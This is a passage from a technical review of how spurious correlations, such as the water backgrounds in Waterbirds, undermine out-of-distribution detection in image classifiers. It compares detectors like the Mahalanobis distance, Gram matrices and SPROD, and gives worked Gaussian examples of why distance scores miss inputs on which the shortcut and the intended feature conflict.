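
Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process (GP) roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. A method that lowered confidence everywhere would produce the same pattern, because it would correct overconfidence under cloud and create underconfidence on clean images. The improvement under cloud therefore does not establish that the GP identified the clouded images as unusual. Whether the GP is worth using depends on how often the user expects heavy cloud.

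The features may have given the GP little information about the corruption. Lehmann and colleagues found that the features of encoders pretrained on satellite images changed less under corruption than those of general encoders, but lost just as much of the information needed for the task. On two datasets where all encoders received the same colour channels, the two groups were equally well calibrated on clean images. Under severe cloud, the calibration error was 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the general ones. If an image's features barely change when cloud hides the ground, they stay close to those of the training data, and any score based on distance between features will classify the image as familiar.

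## Unfamiliar images that share a background with the training data

Most of the tests described so far use unfamiliar datasets, such as house numbers, whose backgrounds and objects both differ from those in the training photographs. These tests therefore contain few shortcut-only inputs like the boat on the lake. Ming and colleagues tested detectors on images in which only the object was new. On their bird images, every detector accepted more than half of the scenes without birds, including two detectors that had rejected over 99% of ordinary unfamiliar images.

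### Three datasets with a known shortcut

Each image in the Waterbirds dataset combines a bird from one photograph with a land or water scene from another, so the researchers could choose how often the background matched the bird. They put 50%, 70% or 90% of the waterbirds on water and the same share of the landbirds on land. The shortcut-only inputs were land and water scenes with no bird added.

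ColorMNIST contains handwritten 0s and 1s on coloured backgrounds. Red and purple are paired with 0, and green and pink with 1. At the weakest setting, each colour is the background for a quarter of the images of each digit, so colour doesn't help predict the label. At the strongest, 90% of the images have one of the two colours paired with their digit. For this dataset, the shortcut-only inputs were other digits on the same four colours.

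CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task was to tell grey hair from other hair, and the shortcut was gender. The training set had 6,136 grey-haired men and 1,262 grey-haired women, with the proportions reversed for other hair colours, so gender matched the label in 82.9% of the images. The shortcut-only inputs were photographs of bald men, whose gender is associated with the grey-hair label but who have no hair to classify.

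For comparison, Ming and colleagues also tested images that shared neither object nor background with the training data, such as house numbers and photographs of unrelated scenes. All the classifiers were ResNet-18 networks, and those for Waterbirds and CelebA were pretrained before this training.

### How the correlation affects detection

The first experiments used the energy score, which is log(exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K)) for logits z_1 to z_K. A high value means the input looks familiar. The score ranks inputs in the same order as the Dempster–Shafer score used with SNGP, because both depend only on the sum of the exponentials. The table gives the FPR95, so lower is better.

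| Training set | Images where shortcut and label match | Shortcut-only inputs | Ordinary unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| Waterbirds | 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| Waterbirds | 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| ColorMNIST | 50% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| ColorMNIST | 70% | 13.5% | 0.4% |
| ColorMNIST | 90% | 30.5% | 7.7% |
| CelebA | 70% | 70.2% | 12.1% |
| CelebA | 83% | 71.3% | 13.9% |

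Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation makes detection much worse. The ColorMNIST results support this well. The Waterbirds evidence is weaker, because the result for shortcut-only inputs had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points over only four runs, and nearly all of the rise came between 50% and 70%. On CelebA the change was only about one point, though the range of correlations was also narrow.

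In the first row, half of each kind of bird appears on water, so the background does not predict the label. Yet the detector accepted 59.9% of the scenes without birds, about three times the share for ordinary unfamiliar images. Apparently, a familiar background can make an unfamiliar image look familiar even when the background does not help the classifier.

Still, the classifiers did use the shortcuts. On Waterbirds, they labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird". On CelebA, they labelled 86.5% of the bald men "grey hair". Age may explain part of the CelebA figure, since bald men and people with grey hair both tend to be older.

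Ordinary unfamiliar images also became harder to detect as the correlation on Waterbirds rose, even though they do not contain the shortcut. The detection threshold may be responsible. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a classifier biased towards the background can have low confidence when a bird appears on an unusual background. A detector that must accept 95% of familiar images then has to lower its threshold to accept some of these birds, so it also accepts more unfamiliar images.

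### Mahalanobis distance and Gram matrices

The energy score uses only the logits. A detector that uses the features might find differences that are lost in the output layer, and Ming and colleagues tested two such detectors.

The Mahalanobis distance describes each class c by the average μ_c of its training features. One covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, describes how the features vary around those averages. The squared distance from a feature vector h to class c is

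(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

and the detector uses the distance to the nearest class. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this means dividing each coordinate's difference from the average by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up.

Sastry and Oore (2020), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices*, look at which features are active together. Each channel of a convolutional layer produces a map of how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. Multiplying two channels' maps position by position and adding up the products gives one entry of the Gram matrix. The entry is large when both patterns are strong in the same places, wherever those places are. These matrices roughly capture an image's style, according to *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gram*, from the documentation of pytorch-ood, a software library for OOD detection.

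During training, the method records the lowest and highest value of every entry for each class. Suppose one entry ranged from 2 to 10 in the training images of waterbirds. If the network labels a new image "waterbird", a value of 7 adds nothing to the image's score, but a value of 12 counts as a deviation. The method adds up the deviations in each layer, divides each layer's total by its expected value, and sums the results.

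The table compares the detectors at a strong correlation (90% on ColorMNIST, 70% on Waterbirds and 83% on CelebA). Each cell gives the FPR95 for shortcut-only inputs and then, in brackets, the FPR95 for ordinary unfamiliar images.

| Score | ColorMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 43.0% (3.2%) | 74.7% (47.5%) | 83.7% (22.6%) |
| Energy | 30.5% (7.7%) | 74.2% (37.4%) | 71.3% (13.9%) |
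| Mahalanobis distance | 15.0% (0.04%) | 69.4% (0.8%) | 78.8% (2.3%) |
| Gram matrices | 4.3% (0.05%) | 58.3% (0.7%) | 81.2% (3.1%) |

On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis distance missed only 0.8% of ordinary unfamiliar images but 69.4% of the scenes without birds. Testing it only on house numbers and unrelated scenes would not have revealed this failure.

A simplified example shows how a distance can fail to flag the boat image as unfamiliar even when the features reflect the absence of a bird. Suppose one feature coordinate describes the bird, with mean 3 for waterbirds and −3 for landbirds, and the boat image has a value of 0 on it. The other coordinates describe the background. They have the same distribution for both classes, and the boat image's values come from that distribution. Within each class, every coordinate has variance 1 and is independent of the others.

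| Background coordinates | Squared distance that accepts 95% of birds | Average squared distance of boats | Boats accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 9 | 0% |
| 9 | 18.3 | 18 | 59% |
| 99 | 124.3 | 108 | 87% |

The missing bird always adds 9 to the squared distance. With 99 background coordinates, ordinary variation in the background is large enough to hide this increase. An indoor photograph whose background coordinates were each 3 standard deviations from the mean would have a squared distance of about 900, so the detector would reject it easily.

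ColorMNIST is the exception among the three datasets. The Mahalanobis distance missed 15.0% of its shortcut-only digits and the Gram matrices missed 4.3%, compared with 43.0% for softmax confidence. So the network's layers still held information that distinguished a red 5 from a red 0, although its output often did not distinguish them.

That doesn't mean the last layer kept the information. Ming and colleagues combined features from all layers, and early layers usually preserve more of the image than late ones. ColorMNIST images also have a background of one flat colour, so most of the remaining variation comes from the digit. In a photograph of a lake, the waves, reeds and reflections vary too.

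These experiments did not include SNGP or DDU. DDU's density resembles the Mahalanobis distance, so background coordinates should dilute it in the same way. Spectral normalization might not fix this, because it helps preserve differences between backgrounds as well as between objects. Both points are inferences from how the methods work, and either method might behave differently when tested.

### What the theorem proves

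Ming and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation for what they call a failure of OOD detection. By their Theorem 1, if a classifier gives any weight to a shortcut, then for any confidence level there is an input with no class content that receives that confidence.

The setting has two classes. Let z be the intended feature, with mean μ in the first class, mean −μ in the second, and variance σ² in both. The logarithm of the ratio between the two Gaussian densities at z is

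−(z − μ)² / (2σ²) + (z + μ)² / (2σ²) = 2μz / σ²

The shortcut s contributes a term of the same form, 2βs, where β is the shortcut's mean in the first class divided by its variance. If the classes are equally common, the best classifier that uses both features gives the first class the probability

sigmoid(2μz / σ² + 2βs)

Now take an input whose intended feature favours neither class, so that z = 0. Only the shortcut remains, and the probability is sigmoid(2βs). To reach a confidence c, one solves for s:

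s = log(c / (1 − c)) / (2β)

A solution exists for every c between 0 and 1, which completes the proof. A classifier that ignored the shortcut would give all such inputs a probability of 0.5.

The theorem does not establish how often such inputs occur. Suppose the shortcut has variance 1. If its mean is 2 in the first class, then β = 2, and a typical value of s = 2 gives a confidence of 0.9997. The classifier would then routinely be overconfident about boats on lakes. If the mean is only 0.1, a confidence of 0.99 requires s = 23, which is about 23 standard deviations from anything in the training data. The theorem applies to both cases, although the second would hardly ever come up. A detector that measured distance would also easily reject an input with s = 23, so the result applies to confidence but not to every possible detector.

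The proof also assumes Gaussian features, a linear classifier on top of them, and a shortcut value that can be as large as needed. It requires the new object to be neutral between the classes, but a real boat may well resemble one kind of bird more than the other. The argument works for any feature with a nonzero weight, whether or not it is a shortcut, so the theorem mostly restates what it means for a classifier to rely on a feature. The evidence that this reliance is strong enough to matter comes from the experiments.

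Some training methods use data from several environments, such as different places, and are designed to keep only rules that work equally well in all of them. Lemma 2, a supporting result, shows that if there are no more environments than shortcut coordinates, and the environments' average shortcut vectors are linearly independent, then some combination of shortcut coordinates has the same best weight in every environment. These methods could therefore accept a shortcut as a stable rule.

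Five training methods designed to cope with different environments hardly helped. On Waterbirds, the best of them reduced the FPR95 for shortcut-only inputs from 74.2% to 70.8%, well within the variation between runs. On CelebA, the best reduced it from 71.3% to 68.8%.

### Breaking the correlation during training

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2023) argues that those five methods failed partly because of how the experiment defined its environments. One environment contained all the images with a water background, and the other contained all the images with a land background. Changing the balance between these environments does not change how strongly the background predicts the bird within each one, so protecting against the worst balance does not discourage a model from relying on the background.

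They instead give each training image the weight

p(y) / p(y | background)

where y is its label. If the two kinds of bird are equally common and 90% of them match their background, a waterbird on water has a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and a waterbird on land has a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The two combinations then count equally in the loss, and the background no longer predicts the label.

With a 70% match on Waterbirds, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC for scenes without birds from 82.1% to 86.9%. The result of the first experiments with an uninformative background suggests why this improvement was modest. Removing the correlation means the background no longer works as a shortcut for predicting the label, but the scene still resembles the training data.

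When Zhang and Ranganath computed the Mahalanobis distance from the last features only, it performed about equally badly at every correlation strength, and on Waterbirds it could do worse than softmax confidence. They therefore also added a training penalty that discourages the features from containing information about the background, including within each class. This improved detection in most settings, but not on ColorMNIST, and on CelebA at the strongest correlation the results varied too much to tell whether it helped.

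They blame the distance's failures on errors in estimating how the features are distributed, and say that a perfect estimate would detect the unfamiliar inputs if the features contained the necessary information. The example with background coordinates suggests that this is too optimistic. Its detector uses the exact distributions but still accepts 87% of the boats, because it adds up all the coordinates. Their explanation may therefore be incomplete, but their remedy of removing the background coordinates makes sense, because it would help with or without estimation errors.

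The method requires someone to know in advance which property is the shortcut. This requirement is easier to meet when the shortcut is a background. On Waterbirds, using the outer border of each image worked about as well as using background labels. The requirement would be harder to meet for a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

### A retest, and outliers that keep the background

*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) compared more than 30 methods on Waterbirds at a correlation of about 0.9, again with a ResNet-18. SNGP and DDU were not among them. The two feature-based detectors did far worse than in the original experiments. On scenes without birds, the FPR95 was 93.6% for the Mahalanobis distance and 92.7% for the Gram matrices, compared with 60.4% for softmax confidence.

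The choice of layers probably explains part of the difference for the Mahalanobis distance. A version that combined several layers, as Ming and colleagues did, missed 62.2%. This would also fit the idea that the last layer loses information that earlier layers keep. Zhang and Ranganath found that results on Waterbirds also depend on the random seed used to combine birds with backgrounds. *Mahalanobis++* (2025), which studied 44 models on ordinary unfamiliar images, traces much of the inconsistency of Mahalanobis detectors to large differences in the lengths of feature vectors. Scaling all vectors to the same length made the detectors consistently better.

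Regmi's own method trains the classifier on artificial images meant to contain only the shortcut, in this case the background. To make them, it computes the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to each pixel value and selects the values with the most influence, which are usually on the bird. It then adds a large multiple of their gradients to the image, which garbles the bird but leaves most of the background intact. The loss rewards the network for spreading its probabilities evenly across the classes on these garbled images. Hein and colleagues used a similar approach with noise images, which contain no background scenery such as a lake.

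This reduced the FPR95 on Waterbirds to 11.4%, and accuracy on the birds barely changed (93.6%, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training). The reduction on CelebA was smaller, from 56.0% for softmax confidence to 42.6%. According to the supplement, the CelebA result came from adding random noise to the images. Regmi obtained 46.6% with the gradient method.

The method also needs careful tuning. Raising one of its settings from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the FPR95 on Waterbirds from 11.4% to 51.8%, with a standard deviation of 31 points between runs. Regmi chose the settings using held-out unfamiliar images, which a user might not have.

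### Pretrained features without fine-tuning

The classifiers in all these experiments learned or adjusted their features on data that contained the shortcut. Zohrabi and colleagues instead kept a pretrained network's weights fixed and used the new training images only to record where familiar images lie in its feature space. On Waterbirds, with 90% of the birds on matching backgrounds and a ResNet-50 as the network, a detector that measured the distance to the nearest training images missed 4.8% of the scenes without birds. Softmax confidence, from an output layer trained on the same features, missed 87.9%.

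Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for detectors that use the features. One would expect this if training on two classes leads a network to discard information it doesn't need to tell them apart. This result is probably the most direct evidence here that the problem lies partly in the features and not only in the output layer.

SPROD addresses the problem that a class's average feature vector mostly reflects the class's common background. It starts with one average per class and classifies the training images by these averages. Landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, for example, are probably standing in front of water, so SPROD gives them a separate average. It then does one round of reassigning each training image to the nearest average within its class. For a new image, the detector measures the distance to the nearest average in any class.

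The table gives the FPR95 with the frozen ResNet-50 on five sets of shortcut-only inputs.

| Training classes | Shortcut-only inputs | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest training images | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | Scenes without birds | 87.9% | 49.2% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| City and country cars | Scenes and objects without cars | 97.3% | 39.0% | 42.5% | 19.0% |
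| 24 kinds of animal | Two other animals in similar places | 83.8% | 93.0% | 79.9% | 70.1% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Photographs with only a shortcut | 74.1% | 90.5% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| Blond and other hair | Bald men | 98.7% | 96.0% | 94.4% | 93.7% |

The good result on Waterbirds does not carry over to all unfamiliar images. Every detector accepted more than 93% of the bald men. ImageNet contains many kinds of birds, so a network pretrained on it has features that respond to whether a bird is present, but it had much less reason to learn features for hair. The Waterbirds images are also composites, so a detector might partly be responding to the edges of the added bird instead of the bird itself.

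The animals and the ImageNet classes are more realistic because the shortcuts were already in the photographs. For example, ImageNet classifiers label a bird feeder with no bird at it "hummingbird". SPROD still missed 58.0% of the photographs in the ImageNet set and 70.1% of the unfamiliar animals.

Vision-language models seem to offer another way to avoid the problem. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, can compare a photograph with the words "waterbird" and "landbird" without training on Waterbirds, so the correlation in that dataset cannot affect it. Maximum concept matching (MCM), a method that uses this kind of comparison, has a published FPR95 of 5.9% on the scenes without birds, but Zohrabi and colleagues also list results of 14.5% and 25.7% for it from other papers. SPROD scored 2.9% using CLIP's image features and no text.

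However, CLIP has shortcuts from its own training data. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested 18 versions of CLIP for reliance on the background. It describes links between objects and settings, such as zebras with grassland and sharks with water, as a major source of spurious correlations in such models. Waterbirds scenes are a weak test of these shortcuts, because nobody chose them to match what CLIP associates with birds. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP-based detectors did much worse on realistic data than on the usual benchmarks. A fairer test would show empty grassland to a classifier that has "zebra" among its classes.

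## Inputs on which the shortcut and the intended feature disagree

Unlike the boat, the sparrow on the lake combines a bird and a background that are each familiar to the bird classifier but new together. A method that measures distance from the training data can flag the sparrow only if the features still describe the bird and the distance gives the bird enough weight. A small numerical example makes both requirements precise.

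### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, the label is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the two are equally common. Every training input has a shortcut feature s (the background) and an intended feature c (the bird). Each feature equals the label plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, or one noise width.

A rule that uses only the sign of s makes fewer than one error per million training inputs, and so does a rule that uses only the sign of c. The training data therefore cannot show which rule is intended.

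The test input has s = +1 and c = −1, so it is a landbird on water. Where the example gives an AUROC, the test inputs have the same noise as the training inputs, and the AUROC measures how well the score separates these landbirds from ordinary waterbirds on water.

### Features that keep only the shortcut

Suppose the feature vector h(x) depends only on s. For the test input x, take an ordinary waterbird x' with the same value of s. Then

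h(x) = h(x')

score(x) = F(h(x)) = F(h(x')) = score(x')

where F is any function that stays fixed after training. F may use the features of every training input. The proof therefore covers the variance of a Gaussian process (GP) on the features, the density in DDU, the Mahalanobis distance and the variance of a Bayesian last layer. It also covers softmax confidence. More training data from the same source would change F, but the two inputs would still get equal scores.

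In the example, the landbird on water has s = +1, which is exactly the average for waterbirds. Its distance from the waterbird class is therefore 0, the smallest possible. Every score computed from these features has an AUROC of 0.50.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found nearly this result in a real network. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it classified with about 95% accuracy, and tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Dogs are a new class rather than a decorrelated input, but the overlap has the same cause, which is that nothing in the training task required the network to tell cats from dogs.

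The proof doesn't apply to scores that use earlier layers or the input itself, or to comparisons between several networks with different features. It also assumes the features have lost c completely, but a real network may only have shrunk it. If the features are s and 0.05c, the landbird on water is 0.1 units from the centre of the waterbirds, or half the noise width of s. A GP with an RBF kernel of length scale 1 and one noise-free training point at that centre would have a variance of 0.01 at the landbird's position.

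The Mahalanobis distance can undo the shrinking because it divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The noise in c has shrunk along with c, so the input is again 10 standard deviations away. But if other properties of the image add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the same coordinate, the distance falls to about 1 standard deviation, and the input looks ordinary.

### Features that keep both

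Now suppose the features are exactly s and c. The waterbirds form a cluster around (1, 1) and the landbirds form one around (−1, −1). The test input at (1, −1) is 2 units, or 10 noise widths, from the nearest cluster centre. About 95% of familiar inputs lie within 2.4 noise widths of their own centre, so any reasonable threshold flags the test input. A GP with length scale 1 and one noise-free training point at each centre has a variance of 0.96 at the test input, close to the maximum of 1.

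Softmax confidence does much worse with the same features. The best classifier for the training data has a logit gap of 50(s + c), so at (1, −1) the gap is zero and the confidence is 0.5. But the noise in s + c has a standard deviation of 0.28, so the gap has a standard deviation of 14 across landbirds on water. About 84% of them get a confidence above 0.95, half of those for the wrong class. This is the most favourable case for distance-aware methods, because distance detects inputs that confidence mostly misses.

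A Bayesian linear output layer falls in between. In the simpler regression version, with prior and noise variances of 1, the variance after n training inputs is about 2 / (1 + 0.04n) at (1, −1) and 2 / (1 + 2.04n) at (1, 1). These are 0.40 and 0.01 with 100 inputs, and 0.005 and 0.0001 with 10,000. The landbird on water, at (1, −1), always has the higher variance, so ranking inputs by variance would still find it, but the variance soon becomes too small to soften the prediction noticeably.

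Li and colleagues observed a similar effect when they fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to the features of an ImageNet network for a three-class task. As the training set grew, the method became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs and approached an ordinary classifier. They argue that epistemic uncertainty is therefore the wrong measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs, since it vanishes with unlimited familiar data even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. This argument is convincing for a model with a fixed number of weights, but not for an exact GP, whose variance stays high in regions without training data.

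### Both features among thousands of others

Photographs have many properties besides the bird and the type of background. Suppose the features contain s, c and 3,070 other coordinates, each with variance 1 and no relation to the label. The total is 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

The squared Euclidean distance from an ordinary waterbird to the centre of its class is about 3,070 on average. It varies from image to image with a standard deviation of √(2 × 3,070), or about 78. Changing c from +1 to −1 adds only 4. The AUROC is therefore

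Φ(4 / (78 × √2)) ≈ 0.51

where Φ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below the given value.

Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation helps, because c varies much less within a class than the other coordinates do. The change in c now adds 10² = 100 to the squared distance. The spread is still about 78 for ordinary waterbirds and 81 for the test inputs, which gives

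Φ(100 / √(78² + 81²)) ≈ 0.81

| Features | Score | AUROC | Landbirds on water accepted (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s only | Any | 0.50 | 95% |
| s and c | Distance to the waterbird centre | 1.00 | 0% |
| s, c and 3,070 others | Euclidean distance | 0.51 | 94% |
| s, c and 3,070 others | Distance after rescaling | 0.81 | 64% |

Even with the rescaling, a detector that accepts 95% of ordinary waterbirds also accepts 64% of the landbirds on water. A boat with c = 0 would be even harder to detect, because the missing bird adds only 25 to the rescaled squared distance. The AUROC in that case is 0.59.

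A GP on the unscaled features has the same problem. Any two images of the same class are about 78 units apart, so with a length scale of 1, the variance is at its maximum for every new image, familiar or not. With a length scale of 78, the variance is informative again, but the extra 4 units of squared distance change each kernel value by only 0.03%.

This limits what a distance-preserving feature extractor can achieve. A tight enough lower bound would prevent the features from losing c, which would rule out the first row of the table. But the extractor would also preserve the other 3,070 coordinates, so the result would look more like the last two rows than the second row.

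Li and colleagues measured how much irrelevant coordinates impair the detection of unfamiliar images in four networks trained on ImageNet. They first computed the Mahalanobis distance using all the features. They then used the unfamiliar test images to choose between 32 and 256 directions in feature space, an unfair advantage that raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar features.

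However, the best directions depended on the test images. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on two others. Choosing directions this way requires knowing which unfamiliar inputs to expect.

Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call their linear classifier's errors irreducible for any method based on the features, since a nonlinear classifier might separate some of the images that the linear one cannot. Still, the linear classifier's error (one minus the AUROC) was over 5% even for a very large network pretrained on images from across the internet, which suggests that bigger networks reduce the problem only slowly.

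### Three conditions for a flag

A distance or density score flags inputs on which the shortcut and the intended feature disagree only when the model's representation retains the intended feature, the metric gives that feature enough weight, and a threshold separates these inputs from ones that are new but harmless.

A few landbirds on water in the training data can weaken the second condition. The usual version of the Waterbirds dataset has 3,682 landbirds in its training set, and 184 of them, about 5%, are on water. If the worked example had the same proportion, the average of s for landbirds would move from −1 to −0.9, and its standard deviation would grow from 0.2 to 0.48. A new landbird on water would then be 4 standard deviations from the centre of its class, down from 10. With the 3,070 other coordinates present, the AUROC after rescaling would fall from 0.81 to about 0.55.

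If a detector fits one Gaussian per class, a few training images in which the background doesn't match the bird can make later images of this kind harder to flag. This would be harmless if the classifier had learned from those images to use the bird, but classifiers trained on Waterbirds often haven't learned to do so.

The third condition can fail even when c is clear in the features. Suppose the features are s, c and brightness, and that photographs taken at dusk differ from the training data by 10 standard deviations in brightness. The classifier labels them correctly, but they are just as far from the training data as a landbird on water. Suppose also that 10,000 photographs include 100 of landbirds on water and 1,000 taken at dusk. If the threshold accepts 95% of the remaining 8,900, it flags 1,545 photographs in total, and only 6.5% of these are landbirds on water. Raising the threshold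 doesn't help, because the dusk photographs and the landbirds on water are equally far from the training data.

Training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs can also make it less accurate when familiar things look different, such as at dusk. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded it for assigning equal probabilities to all classes on a set of outlier images. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on images that belonged to its classes but looked different from the training images.

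### Unusual, or in conflict

A flag also doesn't show why an input is unusual. In terms of the features s and c, the landbird on water is at (1, −1). An input at (3, 1) might be a waterbird on an unusually large expanse of water. Both are 2 units from the nearest cluster centre, so a distance gives them the same score, even though s and c both indicate "waterbird" at (3, 1) and indicate different labels at (1, −1). The GP with one training point at each centre has a variance of 0.98 at (3, 1) and 0.96 at (1, −1), so the input with conflicting features appears slightly less unusual.

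The features can also fail to distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. If they keep only the sum s + c, the landbird on water has the same feature value as an input with s = c = 0, such as a blurred bird in front of fog. No score computed from the sum can separate the two inputs, by the same proof as before.

Something similar happens in the output of real networks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, report that a Waterbirds classifier's logits are close to the sum of its logits for the background alone and for the bird alone. Suppose the water contributes 5 to the logit gap in favour of "waterbird" and the sparrow contributes −2. The total is 3, which gives a confidence of 0.95. An image in which the background and the bird each contribute 1.5 gets the same confidence, although its background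 and bird agree.

*Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) describes two views of epistemic uncertainty that help to explain the difference. In its example of predicting a coin toss, uncertainty is greatest on one view when every possible bias of the coin is equally likely, and on the other when the coin is known to land the same way every time but nobody knows which way.

Both situations give heads a probability of 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty subtracts the average entropy of the individual hypotheses from this total. This leaves 0.19 when all biases are equally likely and 0.69 when the coin always lands on the same, unknown side. A single toss would settle the second case but give much less information about the first.

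The landbird on water resembles the coin that always lands the same way. One rule predicts "waterbird" and the other "landbird", each with near certainty. A single correct label for such an image would be strong evidence about which rule is the intended one, whereas another million ordinary training images would provide almost none. To recognise this situation, a method needs the information that s and c can each predict the label alone. A single distance or density does not contain that information, but a comparison between several networks might.

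Uncertainty about the label has the opposite limitation, because it can be high even when the input is not novel. Li and colleagues found that networks were more uncertain about ImageNet photographs showing objects from more than one class than about other familiar images. The networks' uncertainty separated these multi-class photographs from photographs of unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A photograph of a duck and a sparrow together would be ambiguous in this sense, without any conflict between a shortcut and an intended feature.

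The problem also occurs in language models. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of spurious correlations in their training data and tested several methods for detecting false statements. The correlations led to errors that the models repeated with high confidence. Detectors based on confidence or consistency missed these errors, and larger models still made them. Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't reveal that another reading exists if every answer follows the same shortcut.

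### Evidence that networks keep the intended feature

The best reply to this argument is that trained networks often retain the intended feature even when their predictions follow the shortcut. If so, their features rarely depend on s alone, and the first row of the table describes an unusual case.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it on three versions of the dataset, in which 50%, 95% or 100% of the birds were on matching backgrounds. The table shows its accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. For the last column, they replaced the background of each test image with plain grey.

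| Birds on matching backgrounds in training | Normal test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

When background and bird type were perfectly correlated in training, the network did worse than chance on the worst group, but it recognised the same kinds of birds almost perfectly once the misleading background was removed. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the features learned with the shortcut had lost very little information about the birds.

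This suggests a simple repair, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting. They keep the feature extractor, discard the output layer and train a new one on a small set of images in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the training images showed blond men, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. On a language task in which negation words were the shortcut, it rose less, from 65.9% to 74.7%.

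Pretraining on ImageNet might explain why the features still described birds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a smaller network from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed the intended feature, which was another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck.

When the halves always matched in training, the network relied entirely on the top half and got every image in the worst group wrong. But for the digits and the clothing, a new output layer trained on the same features could still recognise the bottom half accurately. It was much less accurate for cars and trucks, which are far harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. When the correlation was 99% instead of 100%, the new output layer worked well for all three. So the risk of losing the intended feature seems greatest when the correlation is perfect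 and the shortcut is much easier to learn.

Cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, are also decorrelated inputs. ImageNet networks usually follow the texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that shape information may still remain in intermediate layers. Experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues partly support this. Retraining only the last layer on images without their usual texture raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%, so the original features were probably less suited to recognising shape.

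Later work is mostly consistent with this. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a follow-up study found the features from ordinary training highly competitive with those from methods designed to resist shortcuts. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) studied realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that retraining the last layer can improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the new classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

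*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also kept the features fixed but did not use group labels. The method gives more weight to held-out examples whose correct label received a low probability. It finds the few directions in feature space along which these examples vary most, then learns a correction to the logits that uses only those directions. This raised worst-group accuracy by 6.1 percentage points from 72.1% on a dataset of intensive-care records, and by 0.9 points from 93.3% on a registry of heart patients.

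The groups in those two datasets consisted of underrepresented patients, so the results are only indirect evidence about shortcuts. The method also relies on labelled examples that the classifier gets wrong. If the shortcut matches the label in every training image, there may be no such examples from which to find the right directions.

### Recovering a feature is easier than detecting a conflict

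These experiments make it likely that the first condition often holds, at least approximately, but they provide much less evidence about the second. Kirichenko and colleagues recovered the intended feature using labelled images in which the shortcut and the label disagreed. The new output layer could learn from these images which directions to use and which to ignore. A distance or density is computed without such examples, so it has to treat the features by a general rule.

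In the example with 3,072 coordinates, a classifier built with knowledge of which coordinate is c would mislabel fewer than one in a million landbirds on water. The Euclidean distance detects the same inputs with an AUROC of 0.51, and the rescaled distance with 0.81. A retrained output layer can therefore give good results even when detection from the same features is poor.

Someone who has the labelled images can use them to correct the classifier directly, and then has less need for a warning about landbirds on water. They could also compare the old output layer with the new one and treat a disagreement as a sign that the shortcut and the intended feature conflict. Detection matters most for shortcuts that nobody has noticed, and no such images are available for those.

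### The nearest test of distance-aware methods

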